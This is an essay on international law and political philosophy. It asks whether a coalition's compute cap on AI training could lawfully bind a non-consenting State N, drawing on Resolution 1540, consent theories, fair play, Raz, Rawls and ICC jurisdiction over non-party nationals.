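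The vote was unanimous, but *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) lists nine governments that raised objections, including Switzerland, Mexico, Egypt and South Korea. In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004), India's ambassador supported the aim but complained that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had never given it. India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified.

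Pakistan was a member of the Council and voted in favour. But its ambassador, Akram (2004), said in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that a body of fifteen states was not representative. Pakistan had used its seat to obtain changes to the draft. The sponsors made clear that no state had to join a treaty, and they grouped together the five paragraphs that begin with "Decides". Akram reads only these five as creating legal duties, and not the paragraphs that "call upon" states to act.

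Other governments asked whether a Chapter VII resolution might be used to justify war. Britain replied that the resolution authorised no enforcement against states, or against non-state actors on another country's territory, and that any such action would need a new Council decision. Some speakers would have preferred a treaty negotiated among all UN members, though Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report that participants in the debate recognised this could take years.

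The objections did not make the resolution less binding. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat the Council's resolutions as valid unless a court such as the International Court of Justice agrees to review them, and it is disputed whether any court can. Wang denies that the Council has a general power to legislate but regards the resolutions as binding.

### An AI resolution and the veto

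In theory, the Council could do the same for AI. It has wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace, and in 2014 it decided that an Ebola outbreak did. In 2004 it acted partly in anticipation, before any terrorist group had obtained a nuclear weapon. A resolution could declare that uncontrolled training of very large models threatens international peace and require all states to prohibit it.

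The drafters would have to do more than replace "nuclear weapons" with "models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP". Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If N gave D a licence, D would be acting under N's authority, and the ban on private actors would not apply to D. The new resolution would therefore have to forbid governments from licensing such training, which is a far greater intrusion than telling them to police terrorists.

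The Council has given such orders to single countries. In 2006 it decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons, but North Korea kept them. A similar decision addressed to N would settle the legal question in case C, since N would then be breaking the law by letting D continue. That decision would not by itself permit anyone to bomb the data centre, because using force would need separate authorisation or another legal basis.

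The main difficulty is getting the Security Council to adopt a decision. This takes nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The drafting of Resolution 1540 shows that the negotiation takes place mainly among these five. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials spent almost three months writing their proposal, another three persuading the other four permanent members, and a final month on the rest of the Council.

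The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China, and each government can veto any Council rule that would bind it, as well as any later attempt to enforce such a rule against it. Akram made this complaint about nuclear weapons in 2004, saying that the Council could not enforce the obligations of five members that had both the weapons and the veto. N has no such protection unless a permanent member chooses to provide it. If the United States and China agreed on a cap and the other three permanent members did not object, they could impose it on N and almost every other country. A resolution with no expiry date stays in force until the Council ends it, and any permanent member can veto ending it.

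Given President Trump's position, an agreement of this kind looks remote at the end of 2026, and the Council has made little progress with other new dangers. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, although thirteen members voted for it. Wang finds that the Council has largely stopped passing general legislation over the past decade and attributes this partly to lessons from Resolution 1540. The Council still has the legal power to pass such legislation, so this route could reopen quickly if a serious incident changed both governments' positions.

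### Regimes said to hold against everyone

Some lawyers have argued that certain treaties create an "objective regime", an arrangement that even states that never accepted it must respect. The usual examples concern a place or an institution in which the whole world has an interest.

The boldest wording is in Article 2(6) of the UN Charter, which requires the UN to ensure that even non-members follow its principles, to the extent that international peace and security demand it. The article places the duty on the UN and its members, which is how drafters usually avoid a direct conflict with the third-party rule. It matters less now than in 1945, when many countries were outside the UN. Today it is relevant to AI mainly because Taiwan, with its chip industry, has no seat at the UN.

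The International Court of Justice gave the idea some support in 1949. After a UN mediator, Folke Bernadotte, was murdered in Jerusalem, the Court considered whether the UN could bring a claim against a state that was not yet a member. It said the UN could, because the fifty founding states represented the vast majority of the international community and had the power to create a body whose legal existence every state had to recognise. If most of the world set up an AI agency, N might likewise have to recognise the agency's legal existence, but it would not have to obey the agency's rules.

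The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 comes closer to regulating outsiders. Twelve states agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, and Article X commits each party to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, so that "no one" acts there contrary to the treaty. Similarly, parties to the superintelligence draft are to assist, or not impede, measures against non-parties. Not all outsiders have accepted the Antarctic arrangement as binding. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the UN against what it saw as a club of privileged states, and it joined the treaty only in 2011.

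When the International Law Commission drafted the rules on treaties in the 1960s, it considered a separate article on objective regimes but dropped it because states seemed unlikely to accept it. The Commission thought custom could explain the cases that mattered. N's position therefore still depends on whether the practice is general and whether N has persistently objected. The analogy with Antarctica is also weak, because Antarctica has no native population or government and most states claim none of it, while D's data centre is on N's own soil.

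### What lawyers have proposed for AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) instead argues that international law already requires every state to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. The paper regards the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would make it binding without a new treaty.

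If they are right, the duty applies to N, the United States and China, whatever they think of the coalition, and no veto can block it. The argument starts from a weak point because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. It also becomes less useful closer to case C, because a duty to regulate a risk leaves open how strictly to do so. N could pass a licensing law with a cap a hundred times higher and say that it had complied, since nothing in the principle identifies 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as the correct number.

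Experts can try to make such general duties more precise. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that includes Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. The group has issued statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatures, and it plans to turn to AI. These statements may influence courts and foreign ministries, but they are not state practice, and the International Law Commission classes scholars' writings as a subsidiary aid to finding the law. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) argues that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

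Baker considers new agreements, whose binding rules could cover particular uses of AI, the development of models, or the supply of chips. He thinks a small group of states could reach agreement fastest. To answer the charge that such a group lacks legitimacy, he proposes that its members commit to a global regime, open it to any state that accepts the controls, and share the benefits of AI with those that join. His model is the 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a pledge to seek a worldwide ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and was open to all states. Under Baker's plan, the rules would bind N only if it joined.

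## Whether legitimacy requires the consent of states

A coalition that thinks its cap prevents a catastrophe may find Baker's plan far too generous to State N, and may look for a lawful way around N's refusal. There is a moral argument against using such a route even if one exists. It has three premises:

1. States are equals.
2. No equal may rule another without the other's agreement.
3. A treaty regime that binds a non-party rules it.

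If all three claims are true, a regime that binds a non-party is illegitimate, even if its rules are wise. The argument is appealing because it fits everyday cases. If two households agree that everyone on the street must turn off their lights by ten, a third household can ignore the agreement, even if it would sleep better by complying.

### What consent protects

Consent first of all protects self-government. If N's citizens choose their government, and that government decides which international rules to accept, the citizens have some say in those rules. The philosopher Christiano (2015) rests much of his case for state consent on this point in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*. He thinks states are still by far the most important means of making large political institutions accountable to ordinary people, and that international bodies will be accountable to people only through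 states for some time to come.

A consent rule also leaves room for diversity. States have spent centuries building courts, schools and welfare systems that fit together, and a law imposed from outside may not fit them. Christiano adds that nobody knows how best to end severe poverty or slow global warming, so it helps if groups of states can try different methods. One could argue the same for AI, where one bloc might cap the size of training runs and another might test finished models. But this argument holds only if the world would survive a failed experiment and learn from it, which the coalition doubts.

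Finally, the right to refuse matters most to weak states, which have few other ways to resist strong ones. The law professor Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, grants that the rule offers "maximal protection to individual states", although he thinks international law relies too much on consent. But Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, calls consent requirements merely formal protections of sovereign equality. N may refuse, but the rule does not stop powerful states from making it worse off for doing so.

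### Testing the premises

States may not be equals in any sense that matters morally. People are moral equals, but Tuvalu has about ten thousand of them and India has more than 1.4 billion. If each state has one vote or one veto, a Tuvaluan counts for far more than an Indian. Christiano rejects one vote per state partly for this reason. The equality of states therefore has to depend on something other than the equality of people, most plausibly on each government's claim to speak for its people.

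Many governments have a poor claim to speak for their people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* points out that the most important global treaties inevitably include undemocratic states, and that voters have little influence on treaty-making even in democracies. If a state that refuses to join is a dictatorship, its refusal is little evidence of what its people want. Still, this does not entitle foreign governments to speak for those people, because that would give them a second ruler they had not chosen.

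In *Law Beyond the State*, Besson holds that international law does not get its authority from consent, but she offers a democratic argument for treating consent as an exception to that authority. Such an argument would protect N's refusal if N were a democracy, but would do much less for a dictatorship.

Citizens of a democracy are equals, yet they have to obey laws they voted against, which is a problem for the premise that no equal may rule another without agreement. Guzman observes that requiring unanimity for domestic legislation would give small groups too much power, and that people would rightly call it undemocratic. Equality might therefore entitle each state to a fair say in a decision but not to a veto over it.

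Christiano replies with an example in which China and Vietnam decide their common affairs by a single vote of all their citizens. Each citizen's vote would count equally, but the Chinese majority could override the Vietnamese on everything. Giving the two countries equal weight would prevent this but make individual votes unequal. He concludes that majority rule across borders would damage political societies that nothing else can yet replace. This is a good reason to keep a consent rule for now, but it is weaker than the original premise because it depends on the present state of the world's institutions, and Christiano hopes for more centralised democratic ones in the long run.

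The remaining premise is that a regime that binds a non-party also rules it. Whether this is true depends on how the regime binds it. Guzman notes that consent does not protect a state from agreements among others. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, have agreed on practices that harm most other countries without their permission. This may be objectionable, but it would be odd to say that OPEC rules the countries it harms, such as Japan.

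In case A, the host country rules developer D, and nobody rules N. Case B is less clear. If the parties merely keep their chips, they act much like OPEC. If they tell N's government that the whole country will go without chips until it stops D, they use a penalty to secure obedience, which counts as ruling under Buchanan and Keohane's definition. In case C, the coalition orders N to shut down a project on its own soil and threatens to bomb the project if N refuses. The premise plainly holds in case C, so the argument from consent is strongest there.

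### Signatures that prove little

Defenders of consent also have to explain why signing a treaty should matter so much. Guzman's main example is TRIPs, the agreement on intellectual property. Rich countries wanted stronger patents and copyrights, while developing countries preferred the weaker existing rules because these gave them cheaper access to inventions. Negotiations failed repeatedly. In the 1990s the rich countries made TRIPs part of the package that created the World Trade Organization, and the developing countries signed.

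Guzman gives two readings of how developing countries came to accept TRIPs. On the kinder one, they accepted stronger patents in exchange for better access to foreign markets, and both sides gained. On the other, the World Trade Organization was replacing the old trading system, so a country had to accept TRIPs or lose the trading rights it already had. In that case, its signature does not show that the agreement made it better off. N would face the same choice if only members could buy chips.

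Legal tests of consent mostly ignore this kind of pressure. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, discusses the Eastern European countries that had to ratify some treaties and denounce others before they could enter the European Union. He counts this as consent as long as each country followed its own procedures for approving treaties. Christiano thinks states must also negotiate on fair terms, with bargaining power roughly in proportion to their populations and to what they have at stake. He admits that the world cannot fully meet this standard while wealth is so unequal, but he thinks it would help to have open conferences and alliances of poor countries that bargain together as trade unions do.

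Consent can also become outdated. A treaty normally continues to bind a state long after the officials who ratified it have left office, and some treaties let other members change the terms. According to Helfer, certain amendments at the International Monetary Fund bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve them. Each state arguably consented to this procedure when it joined, but Helfer quotes the jurist Christian Tomuschat, who called such advance consent "a pure legal fiction". The same doubt applies to the amendment clause of the superintelligence draft.

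These examples show that a signature is not enough to make a regime legitimate, but the coalition may still need one. Pressure undermines N's consent only because free consent would have had value.

### The holdout problem

A more practical complaint is that requiring consent lets one state block something everyone needs. Helfer calls the result a "participation deficit". Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, only two UN members had joined all twelve conventions against terrorism then open to them.

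Guzman explains the problem using the economic concepts of Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks improvements. A rule is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one state better off and none worse off. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the total gains exceed the total losses, even if some states lose. States that follow their interests will not consent to a rule that makes them worse off, so requiring every state's consent blocks any Kaldor-Hicks improvement that leaves even one state worse off.

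Suppose nine states would each gain 10 from a rule and a tenth, N, would lose 30. The world would gain 60, but N would refuse. The nine could offer N 40, which would leave N ahead by 10 and the others with 50 to share. In principle, compensation can turn any rule with a net gain (a Kaldor-Hicks improvement) into one that leaves no state worse off (a Pareto improvement). But N might demand 80, and each of the nine might wait for the others to pay. Bargaining also becomes harder as more states take part. Guzman notes that 23 states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement, and that talks among more than 150 later stalled.

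The damage a holdout does depends on the problem. Greenhouse gas emissions add up, so if one small country stays out of a climate treaty, the others can still achieve most of what they wanted. In what economists call a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on whoever does least. Helfer counts parts of counter-terrorism as weakest-link problems, since terrorists can operate from whichever country is laxest. Scher and colleagues in effect treat superintelligence the same way, because they think a single failure anywhere would be fatal. If they are right, N's refusal could cancel the efforts of every other state.

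This is a serious objection to an absolute consent rule, but it supports the coalition less than it may seem to. Krisch has some sympathy with the case against consent but calls it one-sided, because it leaves out arguments about who should decide a question. He also cites the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who originally held that good results can justify a measure only if it leaves nobody worse off, but later relaxed this view. On Scharpf's original test, a rule that leaves N worse off by 30 would need some justification besides the 60 that the world gains.

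Guzman's main example is a polluting country whose neighbour would gain more from cleaner air than the polluter would lose, and he assumes that both countries know this. N and the coalition have no such shared knowledge. A holdout in the strict sense wants the common good and is bargaining over the terms on which it will join, while N doubts that the cap does any good at all.

N's doubt does not rule out a bargain. N could accept payment for giving up D's model even if it thought the coalition foolish to pay. If the coalition believes that human survival is at stake, it should be willing to offer a great deal, such as money, access to its own safe models or a seat on the body that sets the cap. The coalition has a much better case for calling N a holdout if N has turned down a fair offer than if N has received only an ultimatum. Other states might start large training runs to extort payment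 for stopping them, but the coalition could limit this by offering every state the same terms.

Guzman's remedy is much milder than his title suggests. He wants international organisations to issue more recommendations and guidelines, and governments to put more pressure on states that ignore them. He regards world government as unrealistic and says the state should remain the key political unit. Helfer's study is also of limited use to the coalition, because it concerns new rules for states that already belong to a treaty or an organisation and leaves out the effects of treaties on non-parties.

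### A qualified right to refuse

Christiano tries to keep the protection that consent gives while dealing with the holdout problem. He starts from a list of "morally mandatory aims" that all states have endorsed and can achieve only together: international security, the protection of people from grave abuses of human rights, the avoidance of environmental catastrophe, the relief of severe poverty and a decent trading system. In his view, a state may refuse an ordinary treaty without giving reasons, but it must explain why if the treaty serves one of these aims.

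In Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, the explanation does not have to be correct. It has to be one about which reasonable people can disagree, and the state must offer it in good faith and propose a workable alternative. A state that meets these conditions is immune, so other states cannot impose the obligation on it. It can lose this immunity in three ways:

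- Its reasons are irrational, for example because they contradict what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists believe.
- Its reasons are unscrupulous, because it wants to benefit from the efforts of others without sharing the burden.
- Its refusal is self-defeating, like that of a group that insists on its own rules of the road when any single set of rules would be safer than two.

Other states may then put pressure on it, and perhaps even coerce it, as far as this is proportionate and prudent.

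In case C, the test protects N at first. AI is not on Christiano's list, but preventing a catastrophe would come under international security. N's objection to the cap does not look irrational. Scientists do not agree on 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as they do on climate change, and even Scher and colleagues present the figure only as a cautious choice. N can also point to dozens of models above the cap that have caused no catastrophe. The coalition can reasonably reply that the cap is meant to stop a gradual advance towards superintelligence, and that harmless steps along the way prove little.

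N would still have to propose an alternative to the cap, such as licensing large training runs and opening D's tests to foreign experts. If internal documents showed that N privately accepted the danger and hoped to overtake its rivals while they paused, its refusal would be unscrupulous, whatever it told the public.

Self-defeat is the hardest part of the test for N. The coalition will say that two separate sets of rules are useless because developers would work under the weaker one. Christiano regards a refusal to coordinate as unreasonable when it would plainly undermine a mandatory aim. But the two sides dispute whether N's higher limit would undermine safety. If 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is safe, N's rules do no damage. The road example avoids this dispute because both sets of drivers agree that collisions are bad and can see them happen.

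Christiano leaves it to "the community of states" to decide whether N's reasons are good enough. A coalition in which only the United States and China can vote is hardly that community, and it would be judging a complaint about itself. It would also have trouble meeting Christiano's other standards, which require consenting states to be highly representative of their people and to have negotiated fairly.

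In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez argues that the account fails to appreciate the constraints that international legitimacy places on national democracies. Christiano takes the objection to be that democracies favour their own citizens so heavily that they can barely meet their duties to the rest of the world. He agrees that rich democracies have behaved badly on aid, farm subsidies and carbon emissions, but denies that voters can care only about their compatriots. If Álvarez is right, N's being a democracy gives little assurance that it has taken the risk to foreigners seriously.

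### Fair play

Some philosophers think that people can have a duty to obey without having agreed to it. They developed their theories for citizens and governments. Debate about this duty goes back to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates explains why he will not escape from prison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he anticipates several modern theories, including those based on consent and on fair play.

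The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955 and John Rawls developed, holds that when people restrict their own freedom for a common benefit, those who enjoy the benefit owe them the same restraint. If villagers take turns cleaning a well, anyone who drinks from it should take a turn too. By the same principle, if a coalition of states gives up powerful AI and this makes a state that never joined safer, that state should give up powerful AI as well.

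Robert Nozick objected that people cannot put others in their debt by giving them benefits they did not request. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it, playing records and telling stories. Nozick thought that a man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. *Political Obligation as Fair Play* notes that accepting this objection would mean rejecting the principle of fair play altogether, not just limiting it.

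One reply is that fairness creates a duty only for those who accept the benefit. *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law* (2011) argues that many states do accept the benefits of international law, and so have a duty to obey it. Another reply, by George Klosko, is that acceptance is unnecessary when the benefit is as basic as physical security. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the suspicion that Klosko is then relying on a natural duty to help provide essential goods rather than on fairness.

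Neither version of the argument from fairness applies to N in case C. One requires N to have accepted the coalition's protection, but N has not accepted it and cannot avoid it, since safety from a global catastrophe extends to everyone. Klosko's version does not require acceptance, but it does require a benefit, and N denies that there is one. If the risk is not real, N has not benefited. The coalition would first have to establish that the risk is real, and it would then have little need for the argument from fairness.

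The fair play argument is stronger if N exploits the pause. Suppose N speeds up D's project because its rivals have stopped and it hopes to gain a military lead. N is then deliberately taking an advantage that exists only because others have restrained themselves, and the advantage is real whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. A strict reading of the principle might exclude this advantage because it is an unintended by-product of the scheme, but the parties would still have a fair complaint.

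### Authority as a service

Under Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis", one party has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons it already has by following the first party's directives than by relying on its own judgment. For example, a patient has reason to take the right dose of a drug, and will probably come closer to it by following a pharmacist's directions than by guessing. This account does not require the second party to have consented or received benefits.

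According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan's defence of international human rights bodies contains a similar idea. Even the best democracies sometimes violate rights that their own constitutions protect. An outside committee that reviews their conduct can help them honour commitments they have already made, which is a reason to heed its findings.

The standard objection is that giving good advice does not give someone a right to command. Stephen Darwall pointed out that someone might save far more for retirement by following a financial expert's instructions exactly. Ignoring her would be foolish, but it would not wrong her, and she could not demand obedience.

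Raz's account works better than fair play when states disagree about facts. N has reason to protect its people from a catastrophe whether or not its ministers believe that one is coming. If the coalition's technical body is better than N's regulator at recognising dangerous training runs, N should defer to it even when the two disagree, since authority would be of little use if it applied only to people who already agreed with it.

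The dispute then shifts to whether the technical body really is better, which evidence can help answer. N could ask how often the body's forecasts about new models have come true, whether it publishes its reasoning, and whether it has ever cleared a project that its leading members disliked. The superintelligence draft does not do well on this question, because the two governments that can veto the body's decisions have an obvious interest in keeping other countries behind. Deferring to the draft's presumption about large training runs also will not help N tell dangerous runs from harmless ones.

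On Raz's account, a body can also have authority over some states and some questions but not others. A country with no AI experts might have good reason to follow the technical body, while N, which has a leading developer, might have less. And a body that excels at estimating risk may have no special skill in deciding how much risk is worth taking for benefits such as better medicine, so N could accept its estimate and still reject its cap.

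### A natural duty to support just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls relied on a duty that people have simply as moral beings. They must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and help set up just institutions where none exist, at least when doing so would burden them little. Like the duty not to be cruel, this duty binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. If it also holds for states, N's refusal to join does not settle whether the rules may bind it.

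A. John Simmons questioned what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone. He imagined an institute for the advancement of philosophers that does excellent work and then bills philosophers who never joined. The institute may be just, but those philosophers do not owe it dues merely because its rules mention them. Likewise, a coalition cannot bring a state that never joined under its authority by mentioning non-parties in its treaty.

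A common answer comes from Kant, who thought that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must submit their disputes to a common law, because otherwise each would judge their own case. This applies to neighbours who share a river, but not to the philosophers, who can live without the institute. If D's training run could endanger people abroad, N and the coalition are like the neighbours and need a common way to settle what D may do.

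Kant's reasoning applies even though N will object that the run endangers nobody. It applies because the two sides disagree about the danger, and one of them will suffer badly if the other acts on a mistaken view. D may cause a disaster if the coalition is right, and the coalition may bomb a harmless data centre if it is wrong. Christiano makes the related point that legitimate institutions exist to resolve disagreement where common action is necessary. So of the three alternatives to consent, this one best survives a reasonable dispute about the facts.

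But the duty it supports is different from the one the coalition wants. Rawls's duty is to comply with just institutions, and N can fairly deny that a body is just if it has only two voting members and reserves advanced chips for those who join. N then doesn't have to obey the cap, but it does have to help create a fairer way of deciding, for example by negotiating seriously and letting independent experts examine D's plans. The coalition has the same duty, so it would have to let N help choose those experts and accept that they might find the training run safe.

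## How the International Criminal Court reaches nationals of non-member states

If State N refuses to help create a common procedure, however fair, the coalition could act against N's citizens instead of N itself. The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, already does something similar. It tries individuals, some of whom may come from countries that never joined it, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Whether the same reasoning could extend to AI developers depends on the source of this power, which lawyers have disputed since states adopted the court's treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998.

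### Whom the court can try

Article 12 of the Rome Statute lets the court try a case if either the state where the crime took place or the accused's state of nationality has accepted its jurisdiction. A state can accept by joining the treaty or, as a non-party, by making a declaration, as Ukraine did in 2014 and 2015, about ten years before it became a party. Ukraine's acceptance allowed the court to issue its warrant for Russia's president. The legal journal JUSTICE gives the example of American forces in Afghanistan, which is a party, and warns that staying out of the treaty does not guarantee that a country's nationals will never be defendants.

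Article 12 leaves a large gap. When a government that has not joined the court commits atrocities against its own people at home, the state where the crimes occurred is also the state of the accused's nationality, so no other state's acceptance can give the court jurisdiction. *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (Morris 2001) points out that even if the court had existed at the time, it could not have tried Pol Pot for his crimes in Cambodia unless Cambodia had joined. The UN Security Council can fill the gap by referring a situation to the court, as it did with Darfur in Sudan in 2005. That power comes from the UN Charter, which Sudan had accepted.

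The rule was a last-minute compromise. *The ICC's Jurisdiction over the Nationals of Non-Party States* (Scharf, 2001) describes the options governments considered in Rome. Germany wanted the court to have automatic jurisdiction over the main crimes. South Korea wanted the consent of any one of four states to be enough: the state where the crime took place, the accused's state, the victim's state or the state holding the accused. The United States wanted to require the consent of the accused's own state, except in cases of genocide. On the last day, the conference's organisers kept only two of the four states on South Korea's list. Human Rights Watch calls the result "very conservative", and it is narrower than either the German or the South Korean proposal.

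The United States then asked for an exemption for acts that a non-party acknowledged as its official conduct. The conference rejected this and adopted the treaty by 120 votes to seven, with the United States and China among the seven. In 2010 the parties agreed that the court cannot try a non-party's nationals for aggression, which means planning or waging an illegal war, unless the Security Council refers the situation. The parties were most cautious about this crime because it comes closest to putting a state on trial, since the judges must always decide whether a state acted lawfully.

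### The argument from delegation

The usual defence of Article 12 has four steps:

1. A state may try anyone for a crime committed on its territory, and it does not need permission from the accused's government.
2. A state may hand this power to a court that it has set up with other states.
3. That court may therefore try a non-party's national for a crime committed on a party's territory.
4. The trial places no duty on the non-party, which does not have to arrest anyone or supply evidence.

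If the argument works, the court's jurisdiction is delegated, and the third-party rule does not apply because the non-party has acquired no obligation. Almost nobody disputes the first step. The disagreement is mainly about the second, and whether the fourth leaves out something that matters to the accused's state.

### Morris's objection

The United States complained that the Rome Statute bound it without its consent. Morris, a law professor at Duke University, thought this oversimplified the objection, since the treaty imposes no duties on non-parties. In her view, it takes away a right. A treaty cannot cancel a non-party's existing rights or give it new obligations, and every state has a right not to have its nationals tried by a court without a recognised basis for jurisdiction. She therefore asks whether the International Criminal Court has such a basis.

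Morris distinguishes cases that concern only individual guilt from cases in which the accused carried out an official act that the state considers lawful or denies having committed. A soldier who murders prisoners against orders falls into the first group, because no government will defend the crime as its policy. Scharf, who rejects Morris's conclusion, gives an example of the second. In August 1998 the United States bombed the Al Shifa factory in Sudan, which it described as a chemical weapons plant linked to Osama bin Laden. The factory turned out to make medicines, and Sudan's president called for the prosecution of the American officials responsible. Scharf thinks an indictment would have been unlikely even if the court had existed, because the strike was an isolated incident. But in any trial, the judges would have had to decide whether the United States had acted lawfully.

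Morris argues that a case about an official act is a dispute between states, even though only individuals are on trial. Governments are reluctant to let judges settle such disputes. Diplomats can compromise, spare a government public embarrassment or leave a question unanswered until tensions ease, while a court usually declares a winner and sets a precedent. A powerful state also loses much of its bargaining advantage in court, though Morris grants that weaker states may welcome this.

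Other international courts respect this reluctance. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs the consent of the states involved, and fewer than a third of UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance when Morris wrote. In 1954 it refused to decide who should receive some gold because the case involved the rights of Albania, which had not consented, even though all four governments before the court had. The UN treaty on the law of the sea lets parties exempt disputes over military activities from its compulsory procedures. The World Trade Organization has an exception for essential security interests.

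The Rome Statute has no comparable protection for official acts, but it requires the court to leave a case to any state with jurisdiction that is genuinely investigating it. This requirement helps a government that agrees there may have been a crime more than one that believes its bombing was lawful and sees nothing to investigate.

Morris then attacks the second step of the delegation argument. States have a customary right to try foreigners because other states have accepted the practice over time, but Morris argues that they accepted trial by another state, not by an international court. If a French court convicts an American officer for carrying out American policy, two equal governments disagree about the law and can go on negotiating. A conviction by a respected international court would damage the United States far more and would also shape the law for everyone else. No legislature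 could correct the court's legal errors, which Morris thinks are likely in such a new field. In 1995, for example, the appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia overturned a trial chamber's view on whether certain war crimes could occur outside an international conflict.

To show why the difference matters, Morris compares delegation with the transfer of a contractual right. A creditor can usually sell a debt, but not if the sale leaves the debtor materially worse off. Handing a case to an international court leaves the accused's state worse off, so on this analogy that state must agree. Morris treats contract law as a sensible test and does not claim that it governs the court.

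Delegation could also be abused. If France arrested an American for a crime in Paris and sent him to Libya for trial in exchange for a French prisoner, the United States could fairly object that Libya has no connection with the crime. States have jurisdiction over crimes on their territory because they have an obvious interest in punishing them, and handing over a suspect does not give the receiving state that interest. Morris concedes that an international court is harder to misuse than a single government, since the Rome Statute needed sixty ratifications to come into force, but adds that in a world divided into blocs, sixty states might all belong to the same bloc.

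Morris argues that reasonable people can accuse a law-abiding state of war crimes, so a state deciding whether to accept the court has to assume that it might one day face such a charge, even if the court's staff are unbiased. For example, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, several distinguished lawyers and politicians called some of the attacks war crimes, and the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal said she would look into the charges. Her successor decided in 2000 not to open an investigation.

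### What Scharf and Akande replied

Scharf, a former lawyer at the US State Department, thinks Morris puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He relies on the case of the *Lotus*, a French ship that collided with a Turkish one on the high seas in 1926, killing Turkish citizens. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected that Turkey could point to no rule permitting this. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927. It held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so France had to identify a rule that prohibited the trial. By the same reasoning, states may create a court with a new kind of jurisdiction unless an existing rule forbids it, even if nobody has done so before.

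Morris accepts that the burden falls on the objecting state but doubts that *Lotus* supports as broad a rule as Scharf needs. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The court also took care to show that Turkey had a recognised basis for jurisdiction, because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. Governments still defend their prosecutions by citing accepted grounds such as territory or nationality, which they would hardly need to do if everything not prohibited were lawful.

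Morris probably has the better account of how governments argue. But Scharf's argument does not need the broadest reading of *Lotus*, since a member state's jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory is as well established as any, and only the transfer of that jurisdiction to the Court is new. Scharf also notes that the United States itself relied on *Lotus*, both to justify trying Germans after the Second World War and to defend the legality of nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

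Scharf's more important reply is that delegating jurisdiction to the court does not deprive the accused's state of anything it had a legal right to. In the contract analogy, he says, the debtor is the accused individual, not the state. A conviction may imply that the state broke the law, but the judges do not rule on the state's responsibility. A state also has no exclusive right to try its nationals for what they do abroad. If another country prosecutes them in its own courts, their government can ask it to stop but cannot insist on negotiations.

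Two British barristers dispute this in a submission to the court's prosecutor published by 9BR Chambers (2019). They argue that the court must not prejudice the rights of non-consenting states, including rights a state claims on behalf of its nationals. Governments have a recognised interest in how foreign courts treat their citizens, but this gives them a say in whether the trial is fair and has never given them a veto over the trial itself. Scharf seems right that Morris has mostly identified lost diplomatic opportunities. Those losses can still be serious, and they help explain why a government may feel the court has put it on trial even though it has no obligations under the treaty.

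Precedents do not settle the matter. Scharf cites a 1972 European convention that lets one country take over a prosecution from another without the consent of the accused's state. Morris replies that no such transfer seems to have happened without that consent when the accused's state was outside the convention. A Council of Europe official told her this. One of the experts who worked on the convention's explanatory report told Scharf that transfers without consent were "not unheard of". Both statements could be true, since Scharf's expert did not say that the accused in those cases came from states outside the convention. The convention's text supports Scharf, but there is little practice to show how a state outside it would react.

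The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the war, is just as ambiguous a precedent. Its judges said that the Allies had "done together what any one of them might have done singly". This could mean that any state may try such grave crimes and that several may do so jointly. Morris thinks it more likely means that the Allies were acting as Germany's effective government, in which case Germany's rulers had consented to the trials. According to a 1949 UN report, the tribunal's wording was too vague to support a definite conclusion.

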